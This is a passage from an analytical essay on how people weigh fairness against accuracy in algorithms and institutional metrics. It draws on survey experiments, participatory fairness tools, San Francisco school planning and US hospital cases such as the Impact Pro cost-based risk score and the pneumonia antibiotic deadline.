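Organisations also have to consider how outsiders will react to the trade-off they choose. Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) studied these reactions in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, using short descriptions of an invented company. The company could use a more accurate hiring algorithm that preferred men to equally qualified women, or a less accurate one that treated them equally. British participants read about both options, learned which one the company had picked, and rated how much anger, gratitude and similar emotions they felt towards the company.

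In a hiring experiment with 113 people and a dismissal experiment with 110, participants condemned the company more if it chose the biased algorithm and praised it more if it chose the fair one. A third experiment, with 261 people, varied how often the fair algorithm picked people with the right skills. It did so either 90% or 60% of the time, while the biased algorithm always did. The table shows average emotion ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

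| Company's choice | Condemnation, fair option 90% accurate | Condemnation, fair option 60% accurate | Praise, fair option 90% accurate | Praise, fair option 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased algorithm | 2.27 | 2.33 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| Fair algorithm | 1.43 | 1.75 | 2.73 | 2.23 |

Participants condemned the biased choice equally whether the fair choice would have meant that 10 or 40 of every 100 people hired lacked the skills. This insensitivity to lost accuracy resembles a protected value. Praise for the fair choice did seem to depend on its accuracy, and at 60% accuracy it no longer clearly exceeded praise for the biased choice (p = 0.07).

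Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues infer there may be a threshold of accuracy below which people stop praising fairness. Two levels of accuracy aren't enough to locate a threshold. With about 65 people in each group, the fall in praise from 2.73 to 2.23 is also only borderline significant by a rough calculation. The emotions were mild, with every average in the lower half of the scale.

These vignettes suggest that a company would not win public support for an accurate but biased hiring model, although the brunette survey alone might lead it to expect that support. The results may differ because the bias here is against women, or because the question is different, since people can resent a company for choosing a biased algorithm even if they would make the same choice themselves.

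### Hypothetical and real votes

Participants in these studies didn't have to live with their choices. When a question is hypothetical, people can endorse fairness without giving anything up, or accept a bias that would anger them in real life. In *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to measure the difference between hypothetical and real choices among crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and label much of the data that AI systems learn from.

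The researchers planned to have 1,000 crowdworkers spend up to an hour transcribing handwriting and then vote on how to divide a bonus, which could depend on the quantity or the quality of each person's work. Half of the votes would be hypothetical. From the other half, the researchers would pick one vote at random and pay bonuses according to it. In each half, 250 people would see only the rules for dividing the bonus, and the other 250 would also see the lowest, highest and average payment under each rule.

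This design would be unusually useful for studying hidden trade-offs. Workers may think a rule that pays by quantity is fair until they see how little the slowest of them would get. Comparing the four groups could show whether such information changes real votes as much as hypothetical ones. But the paper contains a plan but no results, so it gives no evidence on how far to trust the hypothetical choices in other studies.

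Peng and colleagues also hoped to predict real votes from hypothetical ones by estimating the relationship between the two among workers who hadn't seen the payments, then applying it to workers who had. This works only if seeing the payments doesn't change the relationship. For example, the prediction will be wrong if seeing that a rule would cost them money makes people more selfish in real votes but not in hypothetical ones.

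### Who responds to the size of a gain

In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) combined hypothetical choices with a decision about real money. Paying people for a kidney is illegal in almost every country, although thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for a donor. The researchers told 2,666 US residents about the shortage and the law, then described a system that would pay donors. Respondents said whether they would prefer this system to the current one at each of five levels of additional transplants.

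A simple formula, which is a version of the one in the paper, separates two reasons for supporting the system:

benefit of paying donors = *p* + *v* × *t*

Here *t* is the increase in transplants in percentage points, *v* is the value a person puts on each point, and *p* is how much she likes or dislikes paying donors, apart from the effect on transplants. As with the race-specific risk tools, someone with a negative *p* switches to supporting payment once the gain is large enough, unless no feasible gain could outweigh her objection.

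On average, 57% supported paying donors if it would produce no extra transplants, and about 70% did if it would provide a kidney for everyone who needs one. Each increase of 10 points in transplants added 2 to 3 points of support. These averages look as if everyone responded a little, but most people didn't respond at all:

| Pattern of answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support payment at every level | 46% |
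| Oppose payment at every level | 21% |
| Switch to support if the gain is large enough | 18% |
| Other patterns | about 15% |

A logit model with one set of coefficients would turn these answers into an average exchange rate that describes hardly anyone. The 46% have no objection for the gain to overcome, so their answers don't show whether they value extra transplants. The 21% may value them, but even ending the shortage would not change their minds. Only the answers of the people who switched show roughly how large a gain would outweigh their objection.

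In the lender's case, the same average can come from very different groups of staff. If 43% of the staff have a weight below 0.2 and always choose model A, the overall share choosing A is the same as it would be if all the staff wavered between A and B. Disclosing a slightly larger gap would persuade some of the staff who waver, but might persuade none of those with weights close to zero. Researchers can tell these cases apart by having each person make several choices, as Elias and colleagues did.

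Support also depended on who paid. Elias and colleagues varied whether donors received $30,000 or $100,000, whether they received cash or something like a tax credit, and whether a public agency or the patient paid. The amount and form of payment made no difference. Having the patient pay reduced support by about 15 points, slightly more than the difference in support between a system that produced no extra transplants and one that produced enough for everyone. Many respondents thought it unfair for patients to pay for a kidney themselves. A different way of getting more transplants would persuade these people more than a larger increase would.

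The decision about money suggests that the firm opponents meant what they said. Respondents chose whether the researchers should donate to a foundation that supports expanding payments to organ donors, and their own earnings depended on the choice. Among the firm opponents, 21.4% agreed to the donation, compared with 42.9% of everyone else. Some opponents therefore gave up money to express their opposition.

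### Measuring a change in weights

The people who switched in the kidney survey, like the workers surveyed by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, only stated what they would support under different facts. Their answers can differ even if the weight they give each goal stays the same. To find out whether a disclosure changes those weights, researchers need to know what they were without it.

A choice experiment run only after a trade-off is disclosed can't show whether the disclosure changed people's exchange rate. If the lender publishes its approval gaps, runs an experiment a month later and finds a rate of 0.4, the rate before disclosure could have been 0.1, 0.7 or the same 0.4. The surveys on brunettes and explainability have the same limitation, because they measured each trade-off only after people could see it. So do the citizens' juries, whose members voted on the four uses of AI only after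 hearing the witnesses.

A choice experiment uses invented models with stated gaps, so staff can answer without knowing model A's real gap. The lender can therefore measure their exchange rate before it discloses anything. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 after the disclosure would suggest that the staff's weights had changed.

But something else could cause such a rise, such as a news story about discrimination in lending, so the lender also needs a control group of staff who answer both surveys but don't see the real gaps until after the second. If the control group's rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while the informed group's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the disclosure explains 0.2 of the informed group's 0.3 increase. The lender should assign staff to the groups at random, since those who volunteer to see the gaps may already care more about them.

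People can learn from the first survey that an accurate model may have a wide gap, which would give the control group part of the information the lender was hiding. To check for this, the lender can give the first survey to only half of each group and see whether it affects later answers. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, the lender can skip the first survey and compare the two groups after the disclosure.

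Large groups are important because an exchange rate is a ratio, and ratios are sensitive to errors in the denominator. If the coefficient on the gap is exactly −0.04 but the one on accuracy could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the exchange rate could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.8. A study this imprecise would miss a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 and might show a rise that never happened.

Elias and colleagues did include a control group for one possible cause of weight change. They asked a random half of their respondents to judge the morality of paying donors at each level of transplants, for instance whether it would exploit donors or violate human dignity. Support for paying donors was similar in both halves, so considering these questions did not seem to change people's weights. Yet moral judgements were closely related to support. Adding them to a statistical model raised the variation it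 explained from 5% to 30%, though some people may have chosen moral judgements to fit their answers. Most respondents had probably already considered the moral issues, or had made up their minds without them. Elias and colleagues caution that a stronger prompt, such as an emotional appeal, might still have changed respondents' answers.

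## Studies that let people explore the trade-off themselves

In a choice experiment, the researcher decides which options people compare. Other researchers give people a tool to explore the options and let them stop at the one they prefer. This could suit people who, as the research on constructed preferences suggests, form an exchange rate only when they have to choose.

### How a slider measures a weight

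The developer of such a tool first trains a set of models along the Pareto frontier, where reducing the disparity further means more errors. One method is to cap the disparity, train the most accurate model that stays under the cap, then lower the cap and train again. People use a slider to move between these models and watch the errors and the disparity change. The researcher records which model they choose.

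That choice bounds the weight a person gives to the disparity. Suppose the invented lender trains another model, M, that lies between A and B.

| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap | Accuracy lost per point of gap removed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | – |
| M | 89 | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | 87 | 5 | 0.4 |

Someone who moves from A to M and stops will give up 0.1 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point, but not 0.4, so her *w* is between 0.1 and 0.4. Someone who continues to B has a *w* of at least 0.4. It could be far higher, because the slider ends at B.

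The new model also changes some people's choices. A person with a *w* of 0.3 picks B when only A and B are available, but prefers M, by 86 to 85.5, once she finds it. Neither her *w* nor her beliefs about A and B have changed. People who change their choice while exploring may simply have found a better option.

### A slider for court predictions

Yu and colleagues used their court data to build a tool for exploring the trade-off. One control changed the cut-off for flagging a defendant. Another moved along the frontier between total errors and racial disparity, where removing each unit of disparity added about three errors.

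In August 2019, the researchers recruited 301 workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 286 who passed an attention check. Of these, 107 answered the questions without using the tool, 93 used a version that showed each defendant as a coloured dot, and 86 used a version that gave the same numbers in plain text.

People who used the tool understood the trade-offs better. Those without it answered 36.7% of the questions about trade-offs correctly, compared with 55.8% for those who used the version with dots and 65.6% for those who used the text version. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. There were only two such questions, and participants could apparently keep using the tool while they answered, so some may have looked up the answers without learning much. People without the tool still rated their own understanding about as highly as people with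 it, so self-ratings are a poor measure of whether people understand a trade-off.

The 179 people who used the tool disagreed widely about the best model. Of these, 21.8% chose the smallest possible disparity and 16.8% chose the fewest possible errors. The rest chose something in between, and more of them leaned towards reducing disparity than towards reducing errors. People agreed somewhat more about the cut-off. The middle setting, which had the fewest total errors, was chosen by 29.4%. Among the others, more people wanted to miss fewer future offenders than wanted to spare more harmless defendants.

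Nearly two in five participants stopped at one end of the frontier between errors and disparity. Some may hold a protected value. Others may have stopped there because "make the disparity as small as possible" is an easy rule, whereas stopping in the middle requires judging how many errors are too many.

The error counts on the slider also look strangely high. The model with the smallest disparity made 1,651 errors on the 3,000 defendants in the data on race, so it was wrong about 55% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Even the model with the fewest errors was wrong about 42% of the time. Yet an ordinary model that Yu and colleagues trained on the same data was wrong only 28.5% of the time, which implies about 850 errors. If the slider's models fell short of the true frontier, participants were choosing between options that were worse than they needed to be.

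The study can't show revaluation because the researchers didn't ask participants for their preferred model before they explored the trade-off. A choice experiment run only after a disclosure has the same limitation. The results show that participants understood the trade-off better and disagreed about it, but not that anyone changed their mind.

Yu and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the algorithm's predictions before and after. Trust changed for 47.4% of those who used the tool, with 22.3% trusting the predictions more and 25.1% trusting them less. But it also changed for 30% of the people who only answered questions, which means that much of the change had nothing to do with the slider. Someone can also trust all the models less and still prefer the same one, so a change in trust doesn't necessarily mean a change in how they rank the models.

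The participants' explanations show that people can react to the same fact in opposite ways. One thought that an accuracy of around 70% was "fairly good", while another lost trust because the error rate was so high. They had no benchmark for judging the figure, just as people in the evaluability research had none for unfamiliar exam scores. Another participant trusted the algorithm less after the slider showed her that researchers could adjust it to produce almost any result they wanted.

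### Changing priorities during a session

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recorded people's priorities twice. Thirty people without AI expertise each spent nearly two hours with a researcher assessing a model that predicts whether a loan applicant has good or bad credit. The analysis covers 26 of them. The other four didn't assess the model's results because they thought about fairness in terms of which facts the bank should use to judge whether someone can repay.

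Participants first chose and ranked the applicant traits, such as gender or age, on which the model should not discriminate. For each trait, they then picked a way of measuring fairness and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. At the end, the researcher told them that the measures might conflict, that satisfying all of them was impractical, and that they could change their ranking.

Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities. Nine reordered their lists, eight of them by moving only one item. The tenth replaced credit history with age, explaining that credit history is relevant to a loan but age is not. Seven of the ten gave reasons of this kind, saying they wanted more protection against discrimination based on facts that have little to do with whether someone will repay. Five moved up a fact that the law doesn't protect, such as the number of dependents or the purpose of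 the loan, and three moved up a protected or sensitive one, such as being a foreign worker.

These reasons sound more like belief change, or a shift in attention, than weight change. A participant may always have thought that irrelevant facts shouldn't affect a loan, and spent the hour working out which facts were irrelevant. Some participants may also have changed their ranking because the researcher had just invited them to. No comparison group received the same invitation without first exploring the model, so the study can't separate these explanations.

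Participants also learned little about the trade-off. They heard that fairness measures can conflict, but they didn't see, for instance, how much worse the model would treat women if the bank put age first. The 16 people who kept their ranking did so without seeing a specific downside.

The same gap makes participants' strict standards hard to interpret. For several of the most common combinations of fact and fairness measure, they tolerated an average deviation of between 3.2% and 6%, whereas AI developers often allow 10% or 20%. Participants gave up nothing by being strict, because the tool didn't show how many more mistakes a stricter model would make. Some initially wanted perfect fairness and relaxed their limits once they thought about what was feasible. This is a small example of revaluation through belief change, and it happened without participants seeing the trade-off.

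### Officials who learned what was possible

*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes how school officials in San Francisco used an interactive tool to choose new start times for the city's public schools. One of the six criminal justice experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed found it hard to picture policymakers sitting in a room and doing something similar with a tool like theirs.

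The project followed a failure in Boston, where researchers had used an algorithm to design a school schedule that would let teenagers sleep later. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, Boston's school committee approved the schedule unanimously. Parents and city councillors protested, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote.

In Boston, the researchers needed about 30 minutes to compute a schedule. For San Francisco, they used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds. They then narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and built a spreadsheet in which officials could tick their requirements and see the best matches. Lian describes the problem this solved as a chicken-and-egg dilemma, in which the researchers could compute a schedule but didn't know what it should achieve, and the officials who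 knew what mattered to the schools couldn't compute one.

The researchers say the officials started with "many competing objectives that are not even well-defined, let alone prioritized", and that using the tool on their own helped them identify their priorities. By April 2021, the officials had settled on three start times, down from as many as 18. The new schedule saves nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. It also lines up the end of the day at many neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers can attend training, a benefit that someone looking only for the lowest bus costs could easily have missed.

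*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that about 27,000 parents and staff answered a 2022 survey about the change, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved. But the tool may not be the only reason. A new state law required later start times, and San Francisco's schools were teaching online when the officials chose the schedule, so families had no current routine to defend. Without a record of the officials' initial priorities, it is also unclear which priorities changed.

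A related project in the same district shows more clearly how such changes happen. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer describe helping to design zones that would limit which elementary schools a family can apply to. The district wanted diverse schools, short journeys and more certainty for parents. People in the district struggled to list their requirements in advance, partly because some depended on local geography, such as a highway or hill that would cut a zone in two.

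Participants also found it easier to set limits, such as a maximum shortage of school seats in any zone, than to set weights. So the researchers started with limits that at least one map could meet and tightened them until no map could. They saved the last map that met the limits and asked participants which limit they would rather loosen. The answer gives some indication of how much of one goal a person would trade for another, without her having to state an exchange rate.

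The researchers simulated where children would go to school under different maps. In this table, a school is high-poverty if its share of students who qualify for free or cheaper lunches is at least 15 percentage points above the district average.

| Policy | Average distance to school | High-poverty schools | Children who get one of their top three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 1.31 miles | 12.6 | 87.9% |
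| 6 large zones | 1.31 miles | 11.9 | 80.4% |
| 18 small zones | 1.19 miles | 14.7 | 74.9% |

Large zones slightly reduce the number of high-poverty schools but don't shorten the average journey, while small zones do the reverse. With either, fewer families get a school they rank highly. San Francisco's Board of Education approved the zones in 2020 without drawing any boundaries, which put off the argument about these trade-offs. District staff have since narrowed 242 possible maps to 25.

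Suppose an official asks for diverse zones and short journeys, learns that no map provides both, and accepts longer journeys. She may care about distance as much as before. Her first request reflected a mistaken belief about what combinations were possible.

People's requests can also change because they get better at explaining what they want. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, demonstrated this with simulated officials, principals and parents. Language models played these roles and asked an AI adviser to help choose start times for ten schools from 59,049 possible schedules. Each simulated person talked like a real one but had a hidden formula for how good a schedule was for them. Conversations ended with the best possible schedule 65% of the time. A single exchange did so only 17% of the time, even when the simulated person tried to say everything relevant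 at once.

The formulas kept the simulated people's values constant, so better information about the options and clearer communication were enough to produce this improvement. The experiment shows that a series of revised requests, like the ones in San Francisco, is weak evidence that the people making them changed how much weight they give each goal. It doesn't show how real officials behave.

### Exploring alone and negotiating in a group

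The San Francisco officials had to decide jointly, whereas Yu and colleagues' participants could each choose a different model. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) studied both situations with the same 18 people, none of whom had AI expertise. Each person spent an hour alone with a tool that explained eight ways of measuring whether a credit model is fair, and ranked their three favourites.

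Three measures were especially popular. Seven people put a group comparison first. It compares the model's results for men and women, for example, but only among applicants who are alike in a relevant way, such as having similar jobs. Six people preferred a swap test, which checks whether an applicant's result would stay the same if only her gender, age or foreign-worker status changed. Five preferred a similarity test, which checks whether similar applicants get similar results. Two people ranked the swap test and the similarity test equally. Nobody's first choice was equal rates of good credit ratings across groups, although AI researchers use this measure most.

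Seventeen of the participants then met in three teams. The researchers had placed people with similar preferences on different teams, and each team had to agree unanimously on how to measure fairness.

| Team | How the members negotiated | What they agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | They narrowed the list by majority vote, then split three against three and discussed their reasons | The group comparison, with the swap test for people who complain |
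| Team 2 | They each defended their own ranking, then tried to vote but would accept only a unanimous result | The group comparison, then both the swap test and the similarity test |
| Team 3 | They held a debate, led by one member on each side | The swap test, then the group comparison |

Every team settled its disagreement by combining measures, which was easy because members didn't have to give up accuracy or anything else to add one. But in practice, fairness measures often conflict, and a model that does better on one may do worse on another. The teams agreed on a list of goals and their order of priority, but not on how much of one goal they would sacrifice for another. If a developer later told them that no accurate model could satisfy the whole list, the original disagreement might return.

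Team 2 provides the clearest evidence on whether negotiation changes people's minds. After all six members had explained their rankings, the team asked whether anyone wanted to change theirs. Nobody did, but they still reached an agreement. A group can therefore change its plans without any member revaluing anything.

By comparison, 10 of the 26 people in the later credit study changed their rankings while working alone. This doesn't prove that people are more flexible alone, because these participants were ranking facts about applicants, not fairness measures, and the researcher had invited them to reconsider. Still, defending a ranking in front of others could plausibly make people more attached to it. Luo and colleagues concluded that the discussion in Team 2 entrenched its members' positions.

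Groups do have an advantage over sliders, because members can offer each other arguments. In Team 1, one person pointed out that a measure aimed at equality between groups could deny credit to one of two people with the same income. Another realised during the discussion how hard it would be to explain what counts as a "similar" applicant, which she hadn't fully seen when working alone. Such arguments can change people's beliefs about what a measure does, even if their values stay the same.

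The loudest members can also have too much influence. In Team 3, two people did most of the arguing, and the order of the final measures followed the view of one of them. The decision rule also matters. Team 1 dropped its least popular measures by majority vote, while in Team 2 a single objection was enough to block a vote. With other rules, the same people might have reached different agreements.

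When people explore alone, their disagreements stay visible, but someone still has to turn their choices into one decision. Yu and colleagues suggest either letting people negotiate or using a voting rule such as the Borda count, in which each person ranks the models and higher-ranked models earn more points. A vote based on private rankings would at least keep a record of what each person wanted. Luo and colleagues recorded each person's preference before the negotiations but not afterwards, so it is unclear whether members of Teams 1 and 3 came to prefer what they had agreed on or merely accepted it.

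## Four hospital cases

San Francisco's officials could compare thousands of school schedules before choosing one, but hospitals often learn of a hidden trade-off only after years of using a metric, when doctors' reputations or large payments already depend on it. In four well-known American cases, the people in charge responded in very different ways. The case with the clearest evidence of harm shows the least visible change.

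### Extra care for the patients who cost the most

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs their own nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the most widely used products, which GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies as Impact Pro. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells it.

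The software gives each patient a risk score. In the health system the researchers studied, patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

The score actually predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the next year. Suppose two women have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first woman higher, although both need the same help.

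Black patients were more often in the second woman's position. They cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on several possible reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but that didn't help, because the disparity was in the costs it was trained to predict.

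The usual test for bias would have missed the problem. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the disparity only because they also had medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

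To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers simulated a programme without this disparity. They replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients on either side of it were equally sick. This raised Black patients' share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

It would be hard for a real algorithm to match that figure, because the swaps used illnesses that patients turned out to have that year. Even the researchers' model for predicting chronic conditions reached only 26.7%. They also trained a model to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for under each model.

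| What the model predicts | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that trains its model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs finds fewer of its most expensive patients, but it finds more illness and almost as much of the spending that better care might prevent. Even a hospital that cares only about saving money has a reason to stop predicting total costs, because a model trained on avoidable costs finds more preventable spending. That model also selects more Black patients. For most purposes, then, hospitals could reduce the disparity without giving up efficiency.

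Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked randomly from patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The evidence is unusually strong for a case of this kind. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that the true gap in need may be larger, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed.

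### A successful test and an uncertain product

The researchers and the manufacturer next tested a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess of 48,772 conditions fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working unpaid with the company on a better version, with "the goal of rolling these improvements out" later.

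Publicly, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of several things hospitals should consider, and the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures weaken this defence, because doctors could overrule the score but left most of the disparity in place.

GovTech reports that UnitedHealth Group described the model to reporters as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, and it suggests that the dispute was partly about the metric's purpose. Some hospitals have a reason to forecast costs because their contracts make them responsible for the cost of their patients' care. The harm comes from using that forecast to decide who needs help. Calling it a "risk" score makes this mistake more likely, and could encourage surrogation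 among staff who stop thinking about what the number measures.

Soon after the study appeared, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth, asking how they were dealing with biased algorithms, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

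More than four years later, there was still no public evidence that hospitals were getting the improved version. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study, testified at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024. According to the hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, he called the company's response very positive "on one level", because its technical staff had helped rebuild the algorithm. But he didn't know whether the company was selling the new version or the original. None of the companies with cost-predicting algorithms had publicly said they had stopped using them for decisions about health.

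Obermeyer went further in his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), saying that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. That statement covers a whole family of products, so it doesn't settle what happened to Impact Pro. At the hearing, Wyden suggested that 100 million patients were still facing discrimination from such algorithms, and he later presented this as Obermeyer's judgement. But Obermeyer had agreed only that the algorithms were still in use. His own figure of 150 million was a 2019 estimate of how many patients they affected each year.

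The company may have changed its product without announcing it. It may also have kept the old label because its customers wanted to predict costs, or because a new version would have required them to change how they select patients. Outsiders can't tell which of these is true without knowing what the company sells.

In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe similar mismatches that they found elsewhere while working with hospitals, insurers and government agencies. For example, most US emergency departments decide whom to see first partly by estimating how many resources each patient will use. Working with one large medical centre, the researchers asked doctors and nurses which urgent conditions they would least want to miss, then checked the records. The existing method caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

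### Four hours to give antibiotics

Pneumonia can become dangerous quickly, and doctors have long thought that patients do better if they get antibiotics early. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, therefore measured whether pneumonia patients received their first dose within four hours of arriving. Hospitals could raise their score by speeding up X-rays and prescriptions, as intended, but also by giving patients antibiotics before knowing what was wrong with them.

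Suppose 100 people arrive at an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and 40 of them have pneumonia. After four hours, doctors have confirmed 28 of these cases and ruled out pneumonia in 42 other people. The remaining 30 diagnoses are uncertain, and 12 of those people have pneumonia. If the doctors wait for more tests, they meet the deadline for 28 of the 40 pneumonia patients, or 70%. If they treat all 30, they score 100%, but 18 people get antibiotics for an illness they don't have. Those 18 don't affect the score, because the measure covers only pneumonia patients.

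Doctors working under the deadline warned that it encouraged misdiagnosis. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* helps explain why the pressure would fall on uncertain cases. Earlier research had linked late antibiotics to unusual symptoms and crowded emergency departments. In the researchers' department, the sickest patients seemed to get antibiotics fastest, because their diagnosis was obvious. A hospital that already treats its obvious cases quickly can improve its score only by speeding up the difficult ones.

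These patterns also make the benefit of speed hard to measure. If doctors treat the sickest patients first, early treatment can look useless or even harmful, because those patients were more likely to die anyway. If patients with unusual symptoms wait longest, late treatment may seem to cause deaths that had other causes. Simply comparing patients treated before and after four hours therefore can't show how many lives the deadline saved.

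The Joint Commission relaxed the limit to six hours, and the measure was later retired. According to the same paper, there was little evidence for any specific time limit. This probably made the decision easier, because even modest evidence of harm can be enough to abandon a metric whose benefit is doubtful. The officials may have cared as much as before about treating pneumonia quickly but no longer believed that a strict deadline was a good way to do that.

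The six-hour limit was a compromise that kept the incentive to guess. In the invented emergency department, two more hours might allow doctors to settle 20 of the 30 uncertain cases. They would still have to guess about the other 10, and treating all 10 would still improve the hospital's score. Only ending the measure or counting the unnecessary treatments would remove the reward for guessing.

Factors other than the deadline also contributed to misdiagnosis. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* examined 17,290 people treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals and found that 12.0% had been inappropriately diagnosed. The risk was highest for older patients and those with dementia or confusion. Among the misdiagnosed, a full course of antibiotics was associated with side effects. The study did not test the four-hour rule, so it doesn't show how many misdiagnoses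 a deadline would add, but it suggests that the harm was not trivial and that retiring the measure could remove only part of it.

Some researchers have since designed measures that detect too much treatment instead of too little. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* describes two. One counts patients who take antibiotics for longer than five days without a good reason, and the other counts patients who start on unnecessarily broad-spectrum antibiotics. Average rates of excessive duration ranged from 40% to 55% across two academic medical centres and 109 healthcare systems for veterans. These measures could also have a hidden trade-off if they lead doctors to stop treatment too soon, so a hospital that adopts them should also track relapses and deaths.

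### Report cards for heart procedures

New York State publishes the death rates of its heart programmes so that patients can compare hospitals and hospitals have a reason to improve. *Myocardial Revascularization in New York State* draws on 26 of these reports, published since 1994. They cover heart surgery and percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery through a thin tube. The PCI reports cover 1995, 1997, 2000 and every year after that.

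The reports count deaths among patients who have a procedure, not among those doctors turn away. This gives doctors a reason to avoid very sick patients, especially those in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to keep their organs working.

Suppose a cardiologist treats 200 ordinary patients and 2 die, a rate of 1%. She then treats 10 patients in shock, of whom 4 die, although 6 would have died without the procedure. She has saved two lives, but her death rate has risen to 6 in 210, or 2.9%.

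Statisticians can reduce this problem by comparing actual deaths with the number they would expect from how sick the patients were. If they expect 2 deaths among the ordinary patients and 4 among those in shock, the cardiologist's 6 deaths look average. But if their model predicts only 2 deaths among the 10 patients in shock, the expected total falls to 4 and her record looks 50% worse than average. A doctor who doesn't trust the model has a reason to avoid patients in shock even if the model is accurate.

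Surgeons and cardiologists have reported or shown this kind of caution. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier reports of risk-averse behaviour among doctors and hospitals in states that publish results. Such behaviour is hard to prove in an individual case because a doctor may have good medical reasons for not operating on a dying patient, so researchers have to compare groups of patients or states.

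In 2006, New York began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published death rates, which removed the penalty for treating them. It continued to report on everyone else, so someone who valued both public reporting and the care of very sick patients could support the change without deciding which mattered more.

The exclusion also has drawbacks. Patients can no longer use the published rates to see which hospitals are good at treating shock. Doctors may be tempted to describe a borderline patient as being in shock, so that her death won't count. And they still have a reason to avoid other high-risk patients who remain in the figures.

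The exclusion's effect is hard to measure. Singh and colleagues compared hospital stays for shock from 2005 to 2011 in states with and without public reporting, to see whether reporting reduced the use of devices that help the heart pump. But states differ in many other ways, such as how far patients live from a specialist hospital. Nearly all of those years also came after New York's change, so comparing states across the whole period can't isolate its effect.

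A better test follows New York's shock patients before and after 2006 and compares the change with the change in other states. It has to include patients who never had a procedure, because if doctors start to accept sicker patients, the death rate among those they treat may rise even as more shock patients survive overall. In the invented example, the cardiologist who turns away all 10 patients has a better record, but 6 of them die instead of the 4 who would have died with treatment.

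### Fewer readmissions and a dispute about deaths

Nearly one in four older Americans treated in hospital for heart failure in 2006 was back in hospital within 30 days. Some of these readmissions happen because a hospital sends people home too early or without a plan for their care. In 2010, the US government announced the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. It cuts payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to hospitals with more readmissions than the national average for certain conditions. The cuts started in October 2012 and first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

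Hospitals might avoid readmitting people who need to come back, because a patient who returns and recovers counts against the hospital, while one who dies at home does not. The penalties could also harm patients by taking money from hospitals that have little to spare.

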